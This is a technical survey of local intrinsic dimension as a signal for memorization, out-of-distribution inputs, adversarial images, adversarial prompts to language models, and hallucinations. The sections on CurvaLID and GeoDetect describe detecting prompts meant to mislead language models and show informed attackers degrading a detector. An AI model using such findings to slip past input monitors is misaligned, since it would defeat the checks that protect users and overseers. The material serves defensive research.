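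Arnold measured the intrinsic dimension of each sequence by applying TwoNN to its BERT token vectors. A website's privacy notice had a dimension of 2.08, while a travel description mentioning hippos, crocodiles and a lakeside town had 9.07. With about 150 token vectors, the standard error is roughly 0.7 for a dimension of 9. The difference between these two texts is much larger than that, but a difference between 8 and 9 could be estimation error.

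The link between low dimension and memorization held in all four models for the rarest sequences and almost vanished for the most repeated ones. For sequences in between, it mostly held in the large models but reversed slightly in the small ones. Arnold suggests that small models store complex passages because they can't compress them effectively.

Near-duplicates could explain part of the result. Arnold counted only exact duplicates and acknowledges that near-duplicates account for most memorized text. Privacy notices tend to exist in many slightly different versions, so their wording may have appeared in the training data far more often than Arnold counted. Even within the lowest group, the number of exact copies ranges from one to nine. *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models* (2026) separates memorized passages that appear up to five times from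 those that appear more often. It also questions whether word-for-word continuation is a robust definition of memorization.

A passage's dimension, measured with BERT, is the same whether or not GPT-Neo has memorized it or even seen it. The measurement can help predict which passages are at risk of being memorized, perhaps before training starts, but it can't detect which ones a particular model has memorized. A low dimension might instead indicate machine-written text. *Unveiling Intrinsic Dimension of Texts* (2025) cites work in which text from early GPT models had a lower dimension than human writing.

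### Memorization inside language models

A direct test would measure dimension in the model that memorized the data. Domenichelli and colleagues measured LID in Pythia's layers, but they didn't separately analyze the passages that Pythia can reproduce.

Two later studies examine the internals of memorizing models without estimating intrinsic dimension. Wang, Jenkins and Wonnacott (2026), in *Generalization and Memorization along the Learning Trajectory of Neural Language Models*, trained tiny transformers on invented languages, which let them separate memorization from predictability. One language had two million equally likely sentences, so a model that has learned only the grammar needs $\log_2 2{,}000{,}000$, or about 20.9 bits, to encode a sentence. A model that encodes a training sentence in fewer bits must have learned something about that particular sentence.

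The number of bits first fell towards 20.9 for both training and unseen sentences. In the two larger of the three models, it then fell below 20.9 for training sentences and rose for unseen ones. The learned geometry also deteriorated. Wang and colleagues used another language, where words from category M always preceded words from category N, and gave the models artificial words located between the real ones. Early in training, the models treated an artificial word near the centre of category M like a real M word. After long training, the largest model no longer did this even for an artificial word at the exact centre, although it still mostly handled real words correctly.

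The loss of structure between training points resembles an image generator's model manifold breaking up into separate points. Whether LID would fall at the same time is untested here. The dimension of the word vectors might not drop, because the vectors could stay spread out while the space between them lost its meaning.

*LaRA* (2026) looks for test questions that leaked into a language model's training data during reinforcement learning, a late stage of training that rewards good answers. It compares the model's representations of a question before and after small changes. Rewording a leaked question shifted its representations unusually little, while removing the memorized information shifted them unusually far. These shifts in the representations also tended to line up along a few shared directions, which the paper calls directional collapse. A detector built on these measurements beat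 methods that used only the model's output. Directional collapse is related to low dimension, but it describes how representations move when the question changes, not how they are arranged around a point, as LID does.

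## Detecting inputs from outside the training distribution

Two kinds of detector use local intrinsic dimension (LID) to find unfamiliar inputs. One estimates LID from a trained generative model and takes low values as a sign that an input is unfamiliar. The other estimates LID from an input's distances to stored examples, and with this method unfamiliar inputs tend to have high values.

### Simple images with high likelihood

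The likelihood of an image is the probability density that a generative model assigns to it. It can be higher for unfamiliar images than for images like the training data, even though training raises the likelihood of the training images. Kamkari and colleagues found this with a normalizing flow trained on CIFAR-10, using photographed house numbers from SVHN as the unfamiliar images. Using low likelihood to flag the house numbers gave an AUROC of 0.063, so a random house number had a higher likelihood than a random CIFAR-10 image about 94% of the time. A diffusion model scored 0.064. Yet samples from these models look like CIFAR-10 images and never like house numbers.

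Likelihood fails to detect unfamiliar images when they are simpler than the training images, but it works when the two datasets are swapped. A flow trained on house numbers detected CIFAR-10 images with an AUROC of 0.987. A flow trained on FMNIST, a set of small greyscale pictures of clothing, had an AUROC of 0.073 for handwritten digits, while a flow trained on digits had an AUROC of 1.000 for FMNIST.

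Kamkari and colleagues computed the diffusion model's likelihoods more precisely and got the same ranking, which ruled out numerical error as the cause. They also compared unfamiliar images with the models' own samples instead of real images. The flow trained on clothing images assigned digits a higher likelihood than its own samples practically every time (an AUROC of 0.000). A mismatch between the model and the real data therefore can't fully explain the problem, because the model's density is also a poor predictor of what the model itself generates.

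### Density, volume and probability mass

Density is probability per unit of volume, so a very small region can have a very high density and still contain almost no probability. Kamkari and colleagues illustrate this with two Gaussian clouds in three dimensions. Suppose the first contains 99% of the probability and has standard deviations of 1, 1 and 0.001. It is nearly a flat sheet, with an LID of 2. The second contains the other 1% and has standard deviations of 0.001, 1 and 0.001, so it is nearly a line, with an LID of 1.

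The density at the centre of each cloud is proportional to its share of the probability divided by the product of its standard deviations. This gives 0.99/0.001 = 990 for the sheet and 0.01/0.000001 = 10,000 for the line. The centre of the line is about ten times as dense, although only one sample in a hundred comes from there. With a wide standard deviation $\sigma$ and a narrow one $\varepsilon$, the volume of a cloud is proportional to

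$$\varepsilon^3\left(\frac{\sigma}{\varepsilon}\right)^{\text{LID}}$$

Each missing dimension therefore shrinks the volume by a factor of $\sigma/\varepsilon$, which is 1,000 here. If $\varepsilon$ were $10^{-8}$ and only one sample in a million came from the line, the probability density at the line's centre would still be a hundred times that at the sheet's centre.

This also explains why the failure is one-sided. Suppose the unfamiliar cloud had a standard deviation of 1 in all three directions. Its volume would be 1, so it would need a probability of 990 to match the sheet's density of 990, but a probability cannot exceed 1. A model can assign high density to a more complex kind of image only if it generates that kind often.

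The example shows how samples can be rare where density is high, but not why training puts density on house numbers. To explain that, Kamkari and colleagues cite earlier work that found flows respond strongly to sharp edges and to correlations between neighbouring pixels, which house numbers also have. The researchers suspect that other generative models behave similarly.

One rival explanation starts from the fact that the densest point of a high-dimensional distribution can be unlike any sample. In a standard Gaussian with 3,072 coordinates, the density is highest at the centre, but nearly all samples lie about 55 units away from it. *The Signal in the Noise* (2026) describes this explanation alongside later work that attributes the problem to errors in the fitted model instead. *Mitigating the Likelihood Paradox in Flow-based OOD Detection* (2026) notes that likelihoods can mislead even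 when the model fits the training distribution perfectly, and cites an explanation based on the lower entropy of simple images. Kamkari and colleagues object that such explanations assume the two kinds of image overlap, which seems unlikely for house numbers and CIFAR-10. They accept that the entropy explanation partly agrees with their own. Detection results alone probably can't distinguish the two, because simple images tend to have both low entropy and low LID.

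### The two-threshold rule

If probability mass is density times volume, a familiar image should have both a high likelihood and a high LID. Kamkari and colleagues turn this into a rule:

1. If the likelihood is low, flag the image.
2. If the likelihood is high but the LID is low, flag it as well.
3. If both are high, accept it.

"Low" and "high" are relative to the training images. The LID comes from the Jacobian of the flow or from a version of the normal bundle method for the diffusion model. The table gives the AUROC for flows:

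| Trained on | Unfamiliar images | Low likelihood alone | Low LID alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | House numbers | 0.063 | 0.936 | 0.936 |
| House numbers | CIFAR-10 | 0.987 | 0.014 | 0.987 |
| Clothing | Digits | 0.073 | 0.951 | 0.951 |
| Digits | Clothing | 1.000 | 0.006 | 1.000 |

With the diffusion model trained on CIFAR-10, the rule raised the AUROC for house numbers from 0.064 to 0.944.

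LID alone fails whenever the unfamiliar images are more complex than the training images. Even when it works, the LID values of familiar and unfamiliar images overlap, as do their likelihoods. When Kamkari and colleagues plotted LID against likelihood, the two groups separated clearly. The rule accepts only images in a rectangular corner of the plot, so it can't use all of that separation. A slanted boundary might fit better, but drawing it in advance would require examples of unfamiliar images.

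In all four comparisons, the combined AUROC equals the better of the two single scores. The second threshold thus removes the need to know whether unfamiliar inputs will be simpler or more complex, but it doesn't improve on the better single score. The published figures are also optimistic because, for each false positive rate, they use the pair of thresholds that catches the most unfamiliar images in the test. A user would have to choose the pair beforehand. Setting each threshold to flag 5% of the familiar images would flag between 5% and 10% of them in total, depending on how many fall below both.

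The rule did much worse on images that are not clearly simpler than the training set. For models trained on CIFAR-10, the AUROC for CelebA, a set of celebrity portraits, rose from 0.391 to 0.655 with the flow and from 0.360 to 0.648 with the diffusion model. For CIFAR-100, which closely resembles CIFAR-10, the AUROC was about 0.56 with either model. The portraits can be detected more reliably, since an autoencoder designed for novelty detection reached 0.887.

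The size of an image's compressed file also measures simplicity and takes less computation. An older method adds it to the log-likelihood. In Kamkari and colleagues' tests, this method gave an AUROC of 0.939 for digits against clothing, close to the 0.951 of the two-threshold rule. It gave 0.835 for house numbers against CIFAR-10, but lowered the AUROC for the reverse comparison from 0.987 to 0.771. These tests somewhat favour LID, because LID has its own threshold while file size is only added to the log-likelihood. Giving file size its own threshold would be fairer. Kamkari and colleagues did test the steepness of the log-density at the image with its own threshold. It reached only 0.722 for house numbers, so having two thresholds isn't enough to explain LID's result.

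### Reconstruction error

A detector can also score an image by adding noise to it, having a diffusion model remove the noise, and measuring the error, which is the distance between the result and the original. It treats a larger error as a sign that the image is unfamiliar. Javid, Shoushtari and González-Prelcic (2026), in *DUO*, prove that unfamiliar images can have smaller errors than familiar ones, even with an ideal denoiser for the training data. They write the average error on unfamiliar images minus the average error on familiar images as the sum of two terms. The first reflects the mismatch between the two distributions and is never negative. The second reflects how hard each kind of image is to denoise, and is negative when unfamiliar images are easier.

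A denoiser that is ideal for familiar images can have a lower error on unfamiliar ones. For example, suppose a pixel's value has a mean of 0 in both kinds of image, with a variance of 1 in familiar images and 0.25 in unfamiliar ones. If the added noise has a variance of 1, the ideal denoiser for familiar images halves the noisy value. Its average squared error is 0.5 on familiar images and 0.31 on unfamiliar ones. The lowest possible error on unfamiliar images is 0.20, which is 0.30 below the error on familiar images. Using the denoiser for familiar images adds only 0.11 to it.

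Yeats and colleagues estimate dimension from a denoising loss, which is this same error divided by the noise variance. At low noise, a detector that flags large reconstruction errors is therefore close to one that flags high LID, and it tends to miss simple images for the same reason.

Javid and colleagues add a second score. They nudge the noisy image in random directions and measure how strongly the activations of an intermediate layer respond. They choose the layer that best distinguishes images like those in the training data from rotated or flipped copies, so the method needs no unfamiliar images. Across 12 pairs of datasets, the average AUROC of the combined scores was about 6 percentage points higher than that of the strongest earlier methods. The second score describes local geometry, but it measures the size of the response rather than the number of directions.

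### Distance from stored examples

Other detectors compare an input with a reference set of normal examples, usually stored as a network's representations. The simplest score is the distance to the k-th nearest neighbour. *Latent space analysis and generalization to out-of-distribution data* (2025) describes a procedure that scales every stored representation to length 1, finds the distance from each to its k-th nearest neighbour, and sorts these distances from smallest to largest. With 10,000 stored examples, a threshold at the 9,500th distance wrongly flags about 5% of normal inputs.

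The Mahalanobis distance measures how far an input $z$ is from the average $\mu$ of the reference set, relative to how much normal data vary in that direction:

$$D(z) = \sqrt{(z-\mu)^\top\Sigma^{-1}(z-\mu)}$$

Here $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix, which records the variances and correlations of the coordinates. Suppose two uncorrelated coordinates have standard deviations of 10 and 0.1. An input 5 units from the average along the first coordinate has a Mahalanobis distance of 0.5, while an input 0.5 units away along the second has a distance of 5. *Bounding Box Anomaly Scoring for simple and efficient Out-of-Distribution detection* (2026) describes the usual version for classifiers, which takes the distance to the nearest class average. *Scaling Pretrained Representations Enables Label-Free Out-of-Distribution Detection Without Fine-Tuning* (2026) uses a single average for all the data,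 so it needs no labels.

The weighting helps because unfamiliar inputs often leave the surface of the normal data in directions where normal inputs hardly vary. *MaRS* (2026) found that, in two sets of medical microscope images, over 90% of the variance of the normal images' feature residuals lay in fewer than a third of the principal directions, and the unfamiliar images stood out mostly in the others. *Beyond the Class Subspace* (2026) proves that ordinary neighbour distances can barely separate normal from unfamiliar inputs when they differ only in such low-variance directions. Mahalanobis distance can fail too, because practical versions add a constant to every variance to keep the calculation stable. If a direction has a variance of 0.0001 and the constant is 0.01, squared deviations along it get a weight of about 99 instead of 10,000.

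Neither score allows for normal data that are dense in one region and sparse in another. The local outlier factor does, by comparing the density around an input with the density around its neighbours. In a simplified version, with $r_k(q)$ as the distance from an input $q$ to its k-th nearest neighbour, the score is

$$\frac{1}{k}\sum_{o \in N(q)}\frac{r_k(q)}{r_k(o)}$$

where $N(q)$ contains the k nearest neighbours of $q$. If the k-th neighbour of the input is 2 units away, and the k-th neighbour of each of its neighbours is 1 unit away, the score is 2. A score near 1 is normal. The full version replaces each $r_k$ with an average of several distances, none of them shorter than the relevant neighbour's own $r_k$, which makes the score more stable.

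### How varying dimension distorts distance scores

Wilkinghoff and Tan (2026), in *Can We Predict kNN-Based Anomalous Sound Detection Performance from Embedding-Space Geometry?*, write the k-th neighbour distance of a normal point $x$ approximately as

$$r_k(x) \approx \left(\frac{k}{n\,\rho(x)\,V_d}\right)^{1/d}$$

where $n$ is the size of the reference set, $\rho$ the local density, $d$ the LID at $x$ and $V_d$ the volume of a ball of radius 1 in $d$ dimensions. Suppose $\rho V_d$ is 1, and take the tenth neighbour among 10,000 examples. The distance is 0.03 in a two-dimensional region and 0.71 in a 20-dimensional one. A single threshold between these values would flag every ordinary point in the 20-dimensional region.

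Wilkinghoff and Tan also show how this variation weakens detection. If $m$ is the average difference between the log-distances of unfamiliar and normal inputs, and $v_{\text{out}}$ and $v_{\text{in}}$ are the variances within the two groups, then

$$\text{AUROC} \ge \frac{m^2}{v_{\text{out}} + v_{\text{in}} + m^2}$$

For an average difference of 2 and variances of 1, the AUROC is at least 0.67. If differences in dimension raise the variance among normal inputs to 3, this lower bound drops to 0.5, even though the average difference is still 2. The actual AUROC may be much higher.

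One remedy is to divide the k-th neighbour distance by the average distance to the nearest neighbours. In the idealized formula, the density and the size of the reference set then cancel out, so the leading part of the normalized score for a normal input depends only on LID. With k = 1, this part increases with LID. The normalization improved detection of faulty machines from sound recordings in tests with four audio networks. This suggests that ratios between distances are useful in addition to the distances themselves, although Wilkinghoff and Tan did not test LID as a score.

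### Correcting a density ratio by LID

Anderberg, Bailey and colleagues (2024), in *Dimensionality-Aware Outlier Detection*, correct the local outlier factor for dimension. To compare densities fairly, one should count the points in balls of equal size. A ball of radius $r_k(q)$ around the input $q$ contains k points. Around a neighbour $o$, k points fit within the radius $r_k(o)$, and the number of points grows like the radius to the power $d(o)$, the LID at $o$. A ball of radius $r_k(q)$ around $o$ therefore contains about $k\,(r_k(q)/r_k(o))^{d(o)}$ points. Dividing by k and averaging over the neighbours gives the DAO score (short for dimensionality-aware outlier detection):

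$$\text{DAO}(q) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{o \in N(q)}\left(\frac{r_k(q)}{r_k(o)}\right)^{d(o)}$$

The simplified local outlier factor is the DAO formula with every dimension set to 1. Suppose one input has a distance ratio of 1.5 in a two-dimensional region and another has a ratio of 1.2 in a 20-dimensional one. The simplified factor ranks the first as more unusual, but DAO ranks the second higher, with scores of 2.25 and about 38. In 20 dimensions, normal points have very similar neighbour distances, so a ratio of 1.2 is a large deviation. The simplified factor therefore tends to miss outliers in high-dimensional regions, while the plain k-th neighbour distance flags too many normal points there.

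Anderberg and colleagues first tested this on 480 synthetic datasets, each with two clusters of 800 points in a space of 32 coordinates. One cluster had an intrinsic dimension of 8, and the other's ranged from 2 to 32 across the datasets. About 5% of the points, those furthest from their cluster's centre, counted as outliers. All the methods did equally well when both clusters had 8 dimensions. As the difference in dimension grew, DAO with the MLE for LID stayed accurate and the others got worse. For each additional dimension of difference, the AUROC of the k-th neighbour distance fell almost 0.01 further behind DAO's.

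DAO's accuracy also depended on the LID estimator. TwoNN made DAO somewhat less accurate as the dimensions diverged. LIDL, which fits density models to data with added noise, sometimes made it less accurate than methods that ignore dimension. Anderberg and colleagues suspect that neural density models learn mostly from the majority of the data and describe the regions around outliers poorly.

They then compared the methods on 393 real datasets, with 2 to 649 features each. DAO had the best average rank by a wide margin. Its advantage tended to be larger on datasets where LID varied more from point to point, but the correlation was weak, at 0.34 against the simplified factor, 0.23 against the full one and 0.14 against the k-th neighbour distance.

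The result on real data is less general than it looks, because 350 of the datasets came from one collection. Each method also used the k that gave it the highest AUROC, and a user without labelled outliers couldn't identify that k. The datasets were ordinary tables of numbers, not neural network representations. The correction is still quick to try. On 1,600 points, DAO took about 0.095 seconds, compared with about 0.065 for the other methods.

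### Unfamiliar objects in street scenes

Udayangani, Erfani and Leckie (2025), in *SupLID*, use LID to help a network notice objects that were missing from its training data. The network labels every pixel of a street scene as one of 19 classes, such as road or car, and learned from 2,975 images in the Cityscapes dataset. The usual detector relies on the network's confidence at each pixel. One measure of confidence, called energy, combines the raw scores for all the classes. Networks can be confidently wrong about objects very different from anything in training, so SupLID multiplies the confidence by a measure of local geometry:

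1. Group neighbouring pixels into patches of about 200 pixels, and average the confidence over each patch.
2. For each class, keep the 400 training patches whose representations have the lowest LID, as typical examples.
3. Multiply each stored representation by its own LID.
4. Estimate the LID of a new patch from its 400 nearest neighbours in this altered reference set, and multiply it by the patch's confidence. A low result counts as unfamiliar.

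Step 4 reverses the usual direction for neighbour-based LID because of step 3. Multiplying a representation by an LID of 10 moves it to ten times its original distance from the origin, away from where normal patches lie. A normal patch then lies outside the altered set, and Udayangani and colleagues expect it to have a relatively high LID there. Their argument that unfamiliar patches will have lower values is informal, so the main evidence for this step is that it improved detection.

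Averaged over five test sets, SupLID raised the AUROC from 0.884 with energy alone to 0.916. The gains were uneven:

| Test set | Images | Energy | SupLID |
|---|---|---|---|
| SMIYC-Anomaly (unusual objects in varied scenes) | 10 | 0.805 | 0.879 |
| SMIYC-Obstacle (small obstacles on the road) | 30 | 0.987 | 0.994 |
| RoadAnomaly (unusual objects) | 60 | 0.734 | 0.820 |
| Fishyscapes Static (synthetic objects) | 30 | 0.959 | 0.964 |
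| Fishyscapes Lost&Found (real objects on roads) | 100 | 0.937 | 0.921 |

Ten images are too few for a reliable figure, but the improvement also appeared on 100 hidden SMIYC-Anomaly test images. With the threshold set to catch 95% of unfamiliar pixels, SupLID reduced the false positive rate there (the share of normal pixels wrongly flagged) from 73% to 35%. Averaged over the five sets in the table, the rate fell from 40% to 33%.

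SupLID needs no retraining, but the ordinary network with SupLID still did worse than networks that were retrained to recognize unfamiliar objects and used alone. The best of these retrained networks, RPL, had an AUROC of 0.981 on SMIYC-Anomaly, and adding SupLID raised this only to 0.982.

### LID against plain distance on the same features

DAO and SupLID combine LID with other information, so their success doesn't establish that LID is better than plain distance. Udayangani and colleagues tested this by replacing parts of SupLID, with the same network and test images throughout:

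| Score | Average AUROC |
|---|---|
| Neighbour distance alone | 0.776 |
| LID alone, stored examples not multiplied | 0.809 |
| Energy, averaged over patches | 0.887 |
| Energy times average neighbour distance | 0.897 |
| Energy times LID, random stored examples | 0.908 |
| Energy times LID, low-LID stored examples (SupLID) | 0.916 |

LID did better than distance by about 0.02 when each was combined with energy, and by 0.033 when each was used alone. The 0.033 lead came almost entirely from the small obstacles, where LID had an AUROC of 0.838 and distance had 0.654. Distance was slightly better on the two Fishyscapes sets, and the two methods were equal on RoadAnomaly. Used alone, both did much worse than energy.

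Adding LID to a good classifier score therefore seems to help modestly. One experiment with one network is little evidence, and the altered reference set makes it hard to tell how an ordinary LID estimate would compare with distance if each were combined with that score.

### Low LID or high LID

The two-threshold rule flags images with low LID, while Anderberg and colleagues cite evidence that outliers tend to have high LID. Both can be right because they rely on different kinds of LID estimate. A generative model's LID describes the model manifold, where a mostly smooth picture such as a house number can vary in few directions. A neighbour-based estimate depends on the stored examples and is high for any input far from all of them, even a simple one like the point above the flat sheet.

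Both patterns have exceptions. Model-based LID is high for unfamiliar images that are more complex than the training data. For example, the AUROC was 0.014 for CIFAR-10 images in a model trained on house numbers. Neighbour-based LID can be low for an unfamiliar input that lies close to a few near-copies in the reference set.

Plain distance can also make an unusual input look normal, particularly if the input is near the middle of the data. Suppose the normal images are all about 10 units from their average, in unrelated directions. Two of them are then typically about 14 units apart. A solid grey image at the average is only about 10 units from each, so by distance it looks more normal than they do.

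Saghir (2026), in *Useful Features, Backward Scores*, found a similar reversal in language models. He used nine numbers per text to summarize how a model's internal activity changes from layer to layer. The reference set contained ordinary texts, and the "unfamiliar" texts were toxic, ironic or otherwise different in kind, though not necessarily from another source. On hate speech, a classifier trained on labelled examples reached an AUROC of 0.644 with these numbers, so they contained useful information. The Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of 0.444, which is below chance (0.5) because hate speech tended to be closer to the reference set than ordinary text was.

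A group's average squared distance from the reference average is the squared distance of its centre plus the spread of its members around that centre. For nine standardized features, normal texts have an average squared Mahalanobis distance of about 9, all of it from spread. If the centre of the hate speech contributes 1 and its spread 6, the total is 7, so these texts are on average closer to the reference average than normal texts are. Saghir found this pattern in the reversed comparisons, where the unfamiliar group's centre was further away but its members were less spread out. Artificially giving both groups the same spread raised the AUROC for hate speech from 0.444 to 0.545, but lowered it for spam from 0.742 to 0.636.

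*AP-OOD* (2026) reports a case in which distance measures tended to rate text from outside the training distribution as more familiar than text from inside it. For a small Pythia model trained on the Pile, the AUROC for detecting posts from the forum 4chan was 0.353 with the Mahalanobis distance and 0.393 with neighbour distance, both below the chance level of 0.5. Using the model's perplexity gave 0.651. For Twitter posts, the Mahalanobis distance gave 0.979.

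Differences in length can also make a score look better than it is. In Saghir's tests, one existing detector had an AUROC of 0.919 on spam, but only 0.530 when he compared normal and spam messages of similar length. LID estimates for text also vary with length, so a test of LID on text needs to compare texts of similar length too.

Someone who can't predict whether unfamiliar inputs will be simpler or more complex than normal ones could flag both unusually low and unusually high LID. To keep the false positive rate at 5%, each threshold could flag only 2.5% of normal inputs, so the detector would catch fewer unfamiliar inputs than a one-sided test in the right direction. It would also miss unfamiliar inputs with ordinary LID.

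## Detecting adversarial inputs and false answers

Adversarial images look ordinary to people, and a language model's false answers can read as smoothly as true ones. Detectors based on local intrinsic dimension (LID) catch many adversarial inputs, but most are trained on labelled examples of the attack, and simple distance scores often work as well. The evidence on false answers conflicts, as one study found that LID detected them better than several standard methods, while a later one found it barely better than guessing.

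### LID at every layer of an image classifier

Adversarial inputs lie close to normal data, so density estimates can miss them. *Characterizing Adversarial Subspaces Using Local Intrinsic Dimensionality* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2018) illustrates this with a normal point and an adversarial point that each have 50 neighbours at the same average distance. A density estimate gives both points the same value, but the estimated local intrinsic dimensionality (LID) is 1.53 for the normal point and 4.36 for the adversarial one.

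Adversarial images are expected to have high local intrinsic dimension (LID) for two reasons. An attack can change every pixel, so it tends to push the image off the low-dimensional surface of normal images. The altered image's neighbours also probably come from several classes, whose surfaces together span more dimensions than any one of them.

Their detector works as follows:

1. Take 100 normal images and make two altered copies of each, one adversarial and one with random noise of the same size.
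2. At every layer of the classifier, estimate the LID of each original and each copy from its 20 or 30 nearest neighbours among the 100 normal images.
3. Train a logistic regression, which scores an image by a weighted sum of these estimates, to separate the adversarial copies from everything else.

Training on the noisy copies helps the detector ignore harmless changes. Each estimate uses 20 neighbours, a fifth of the batch, so it is hardly local. Increasing the batch size to 1,000 improved detection.

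Ma, Li and colleagues tested a detector based on local intrinsic dimensionality (LID) against five attacks on each of three datasets (MNIST, CIFAR-10 and SVHN). Its AUROC ranged from 0.82 to nearly 1.00, and in all 15 comparisons it scored higher than a detector combining density with the network's uncertainty. Against the attack they considered strongest, LID scored 0.992, 0.989 and 0.976 on the three datasets, compared with 0.954, 0.938 and 0.907 for the other detector. On CIFAR-10, LID was informative only in the fully connected layers near the end of the network, and it separated adversarial images from the rest best at the final output.

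They also trained the detector on the simplest attack and tested it on the other four, using CIFAR-10, and it reached an AUROC between 0.82 and 0.93. A detector based on uncertainty alone dropped to 0.03 on one of these attacks, because the altered images made the network more certain than normal images did. LID did well on this test, but all five attacks make small changes that alter the predicted label, so the test covers new variants of a known kind of attack. In the paper's own tests, the detector also withstood an attacker who knew about it, but later evaluations found perturbed inputs that it missed.

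### Why a perturbation should raise LID

Weerasinghe, Alpcan and colleagues (2021), in *Local Intrinsic Dimensionality Signals Adversarial Perturbations*, looked for a mathematical reason. They consider a normal point $a$, its altered version $b$ and another normal point $c$. Let $s$ be the distance from $b$ to $a$, $y$ the distance from $b$ to $c$, and $F(r)$ the share of the data within distance $r$ of $b$. If $F$ grows like a power of $r$, then

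$$\text{LID}(b) \approx \frac{\ln\left(F(y)/F(s)\right)}{\ln\left(y/s\right)}$$

Suppose $a$ and $c$ are 1 unit apart and the attack moves $a$ a distance $s$ to $b$, at right angles to the line between $a$ and $c$. The distance from $b$ to $c$ is then $y = \sqrt{1+s^2}$. Suppose also that ten times as many points lie within $y$ of $b$ as within $s$ of it. A move of 0.5 units gives an LID of about 2.9, and a move of 2 units gives about 21. The LID rises because the distances from $b$ to normal points become more alike as $b$ moves away. The example keeps the tenfold ratio fixed, whereas a real move would change it. For the general case, Weerasinghe and colleagues give upper and lower bounds on the LID of $b$ and show that the lower bound in particular tends to rise with the size of the change.

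This doesn't fully explain the detector's success. Adversarial changes are small by design, and a lower bound that rises with the size of the change guarantees little for small ones. The noisy copies in Ma, Li and colleagues' experiments had changes as large in pixels as the adversarial ones, yet their LIDs at the output layer were almost the same as those of untouched images, so the direction of the change must matter. An adversarial change probably grows as it passes through the network, while random noise mostly averages out. If so, the bound is more relevant to late layers than to pixels.

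### Vision-language models

Vision-language models such as CLIP place images and text in a shared space, where a picture of a dog lies near the words "a photo of a dog". In *GeoDetect*, Hasanebrahimi, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested four detection scores on these models. Three use the image's final representation: the average distance to its ten nearest neighbours, the Mahalanobis distance, and a density estimate. The fourth uses a logistic regression to combine the LID values from each layer, as in the 2018 detector. For models that merge image and text into one representation, LID is also computed on the merged representation.

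The researchers mixed equal numbers of clean and attacked images, used 80% of them to fit the detectors, and tested on the remaining 20%. The logistic regression therefore learned from examples of the attack it later had to detect. The other three scores use attacked images only to set a threshold, which doesn't affect the AUROC, so their AUROCs show what clean data alone can achieve. The table gives results for ImageNet, the hardest of five datasets:

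| Model | Target of the attack | LID | Neighbour distance | Mahalanobis distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP (convolutional) | Image representation | 0.993 | 0.997 | 0.966 |
| ALBEF | Image representation | 0.919 | 0.986 | 0.999 |
| ALBEF | Merged representation | 0.788 | 0.519 | 0.814 |

Across all five datasets, neighbour distance did at least as well as LID in every comparison on this version of CLIP, and the same was true of Mahalanobis distance on ALBEF. LID's use of labelled examples therefore gave it no advantage over the better distance score for each model. The LID estimate was also hardly local, since for CLIP it used 100 neighbours from a batch of 128.

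LID had a clear advantage in one setting, matching images with captions when the attack targeted the merged representation. On the Flickr30k dataset, its AUROC was 0.743 for ALBEF and 0.847 for TCL, a similar model, compared with 0.548 and 0.329 for neighbour distance. However, the comparison favours LID because neighbour distance was measured only on the image representation. The test also did not include the Mahalanobis distance.

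Hasanebrahimi and colleagues prove that an attacked image is, on average, further from a random clean image than an unaltered image is. They assume that representations are normally distributed and that attacks push images well off the surface of clean data. The theorem directly supports distance scores, but it supports LID only if the distances also become more alike.

The paper describes the detector as robust to another attack, SGA, and to attackers who know about the detector, but the results for informed attackers are mixed. With the transformer version of CLIP on Flickr30k, LID's AUROC fell from 0.994 to 0.316, which is worse than guessing, and neighbour distance's AUROC fell from 1.000 to 0.612. With TCL, LID's AUROC fell only from 0.909 to 0.772.

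### Prompts that try to mislead a language model

An adversarial prompt is a text meant to make a language model produce harmful or wrong output. Yung, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *CurvaLID*, detect such prompts before they reach the model. They first train a small separate network to tell which of four collections a normal prompt comes from. Its last hidden layer gives one vector per prompt, from which they estimate LID with a formula that uses the average distance $m$ to the nearest $k-1$ neighbours:

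$$\widehat{\text{LID}} = \frac{m}{r_k - m}$$

For neighbours at distances 1.0, 1.1, 1.2 and 1.3, $m$ is 1.1 and the estimate is 5.5, close to the MLE's 5.9.

The second feature measures how sharply the text changes direction from word to word. For consecutive word vectors $u$ and $v$ at an angle $\theta$, the curvature is

$$\frac{\theta}{1/\lVert u\rVert + 1/\lVert v\rVert}$$

Two vectors of length 2 at an angle of 0.5 radians have a curvature of 0.5. Doubling both lengths would raise the curvature to 1.0, so unlike LID, this measure depends on the scale of the vectors. Yung and colleagues compute it at two layers of the small network, which gives three features per prompt.

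Adversarial prompts had an average local intrinsic dimension (LID) of 19.5, compared with 3.5 for normal prompts, and their average curvature was at least 30% higher. When LID was estimated for single words, however, both kinds of prompt averaged about 10, because a word's nearest neighbours were mostly punctuation and common words such as articles. A single estimate from all the words in a prompt mainly reflected the prompt's length, with which it had a rank correlation of 0.98.

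A classifier trained on labelled adversarial and normal prompts was 99.2% accurate with all three features and 95% accurate with LID alone. It detected every adversarial prompt in the main test and wrongly flagged 1.6% of the normal ones.

The normal and adversarial prompts came from different collections, which may explain part of this success. Yung and colleagues addressed this by training on two of the normal collections and testing on the other two, and accuracy was still 0.982. Their test on nine other languages is less convincing because they compared adversarial prompts in those languages with normal prompts from the same four English collections. A detector that merely recognized non-English text would also have scored well.

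### LID of true and false answers

A hallucination is a fluent but false or unsupported statement by a language model. In *Characterizing Truthfulness in Large Language Model Generations with Local Intrinsic Dimension*, Yin, Srinivasa and Chang (2024) suggested that true answers resemble ordinary human writing and therefore have a simple structure. A false answer mixes the human-written question with text from the model's own, different distribution, which should raise its local intrinsic dimension (LID).

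They tested this on Llama-2 models with 7 and 13 billion parameters, using 2,000 questions from each of four datasets (CoQA, TydiQA, TriviaQA and HotpotQA). They counted an answer as correct if its wording overlapped enough with the reference answer. For each answer they took the last token's representation and estimated LID from its 500 nearest neighbours among other answers. They chose the layer without using labels, taking the one just after the layer with the highest total LID, because detection tended to peak one or two layers after LID did.

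Correct answers had lower dimension on average. With the MLE, the averages were 9.4 for correct and 12.4 for false answers on TriviaQA, and 14.5 and 16.6 on CoQA. Yin and colleagues also used a corrected MLE, which repeats the estimate at several neighbourhood sizes and extrapolates to a size of zero. The table shows the average AUROC over the four datasets:

| Method | Llama-2-7B | Llama-2-13B |
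|---|---|---|
| LID, corrected MLE | 0.746 | 0.764 |
| LID, ordinary MLE | 0.737 | 0.751 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.694 | 0.736 |
| Classifier trained on 3,000 labelled examples | 0.614 | 0.618 |
| P(True) | 0.540 | 0.576 |

Semantic entropy samples ten answers, groups those with the same meaning and measures how much the answers vary in meaning. P(True) prompts the model to label its answer true or false and uses the probability of the word "True".

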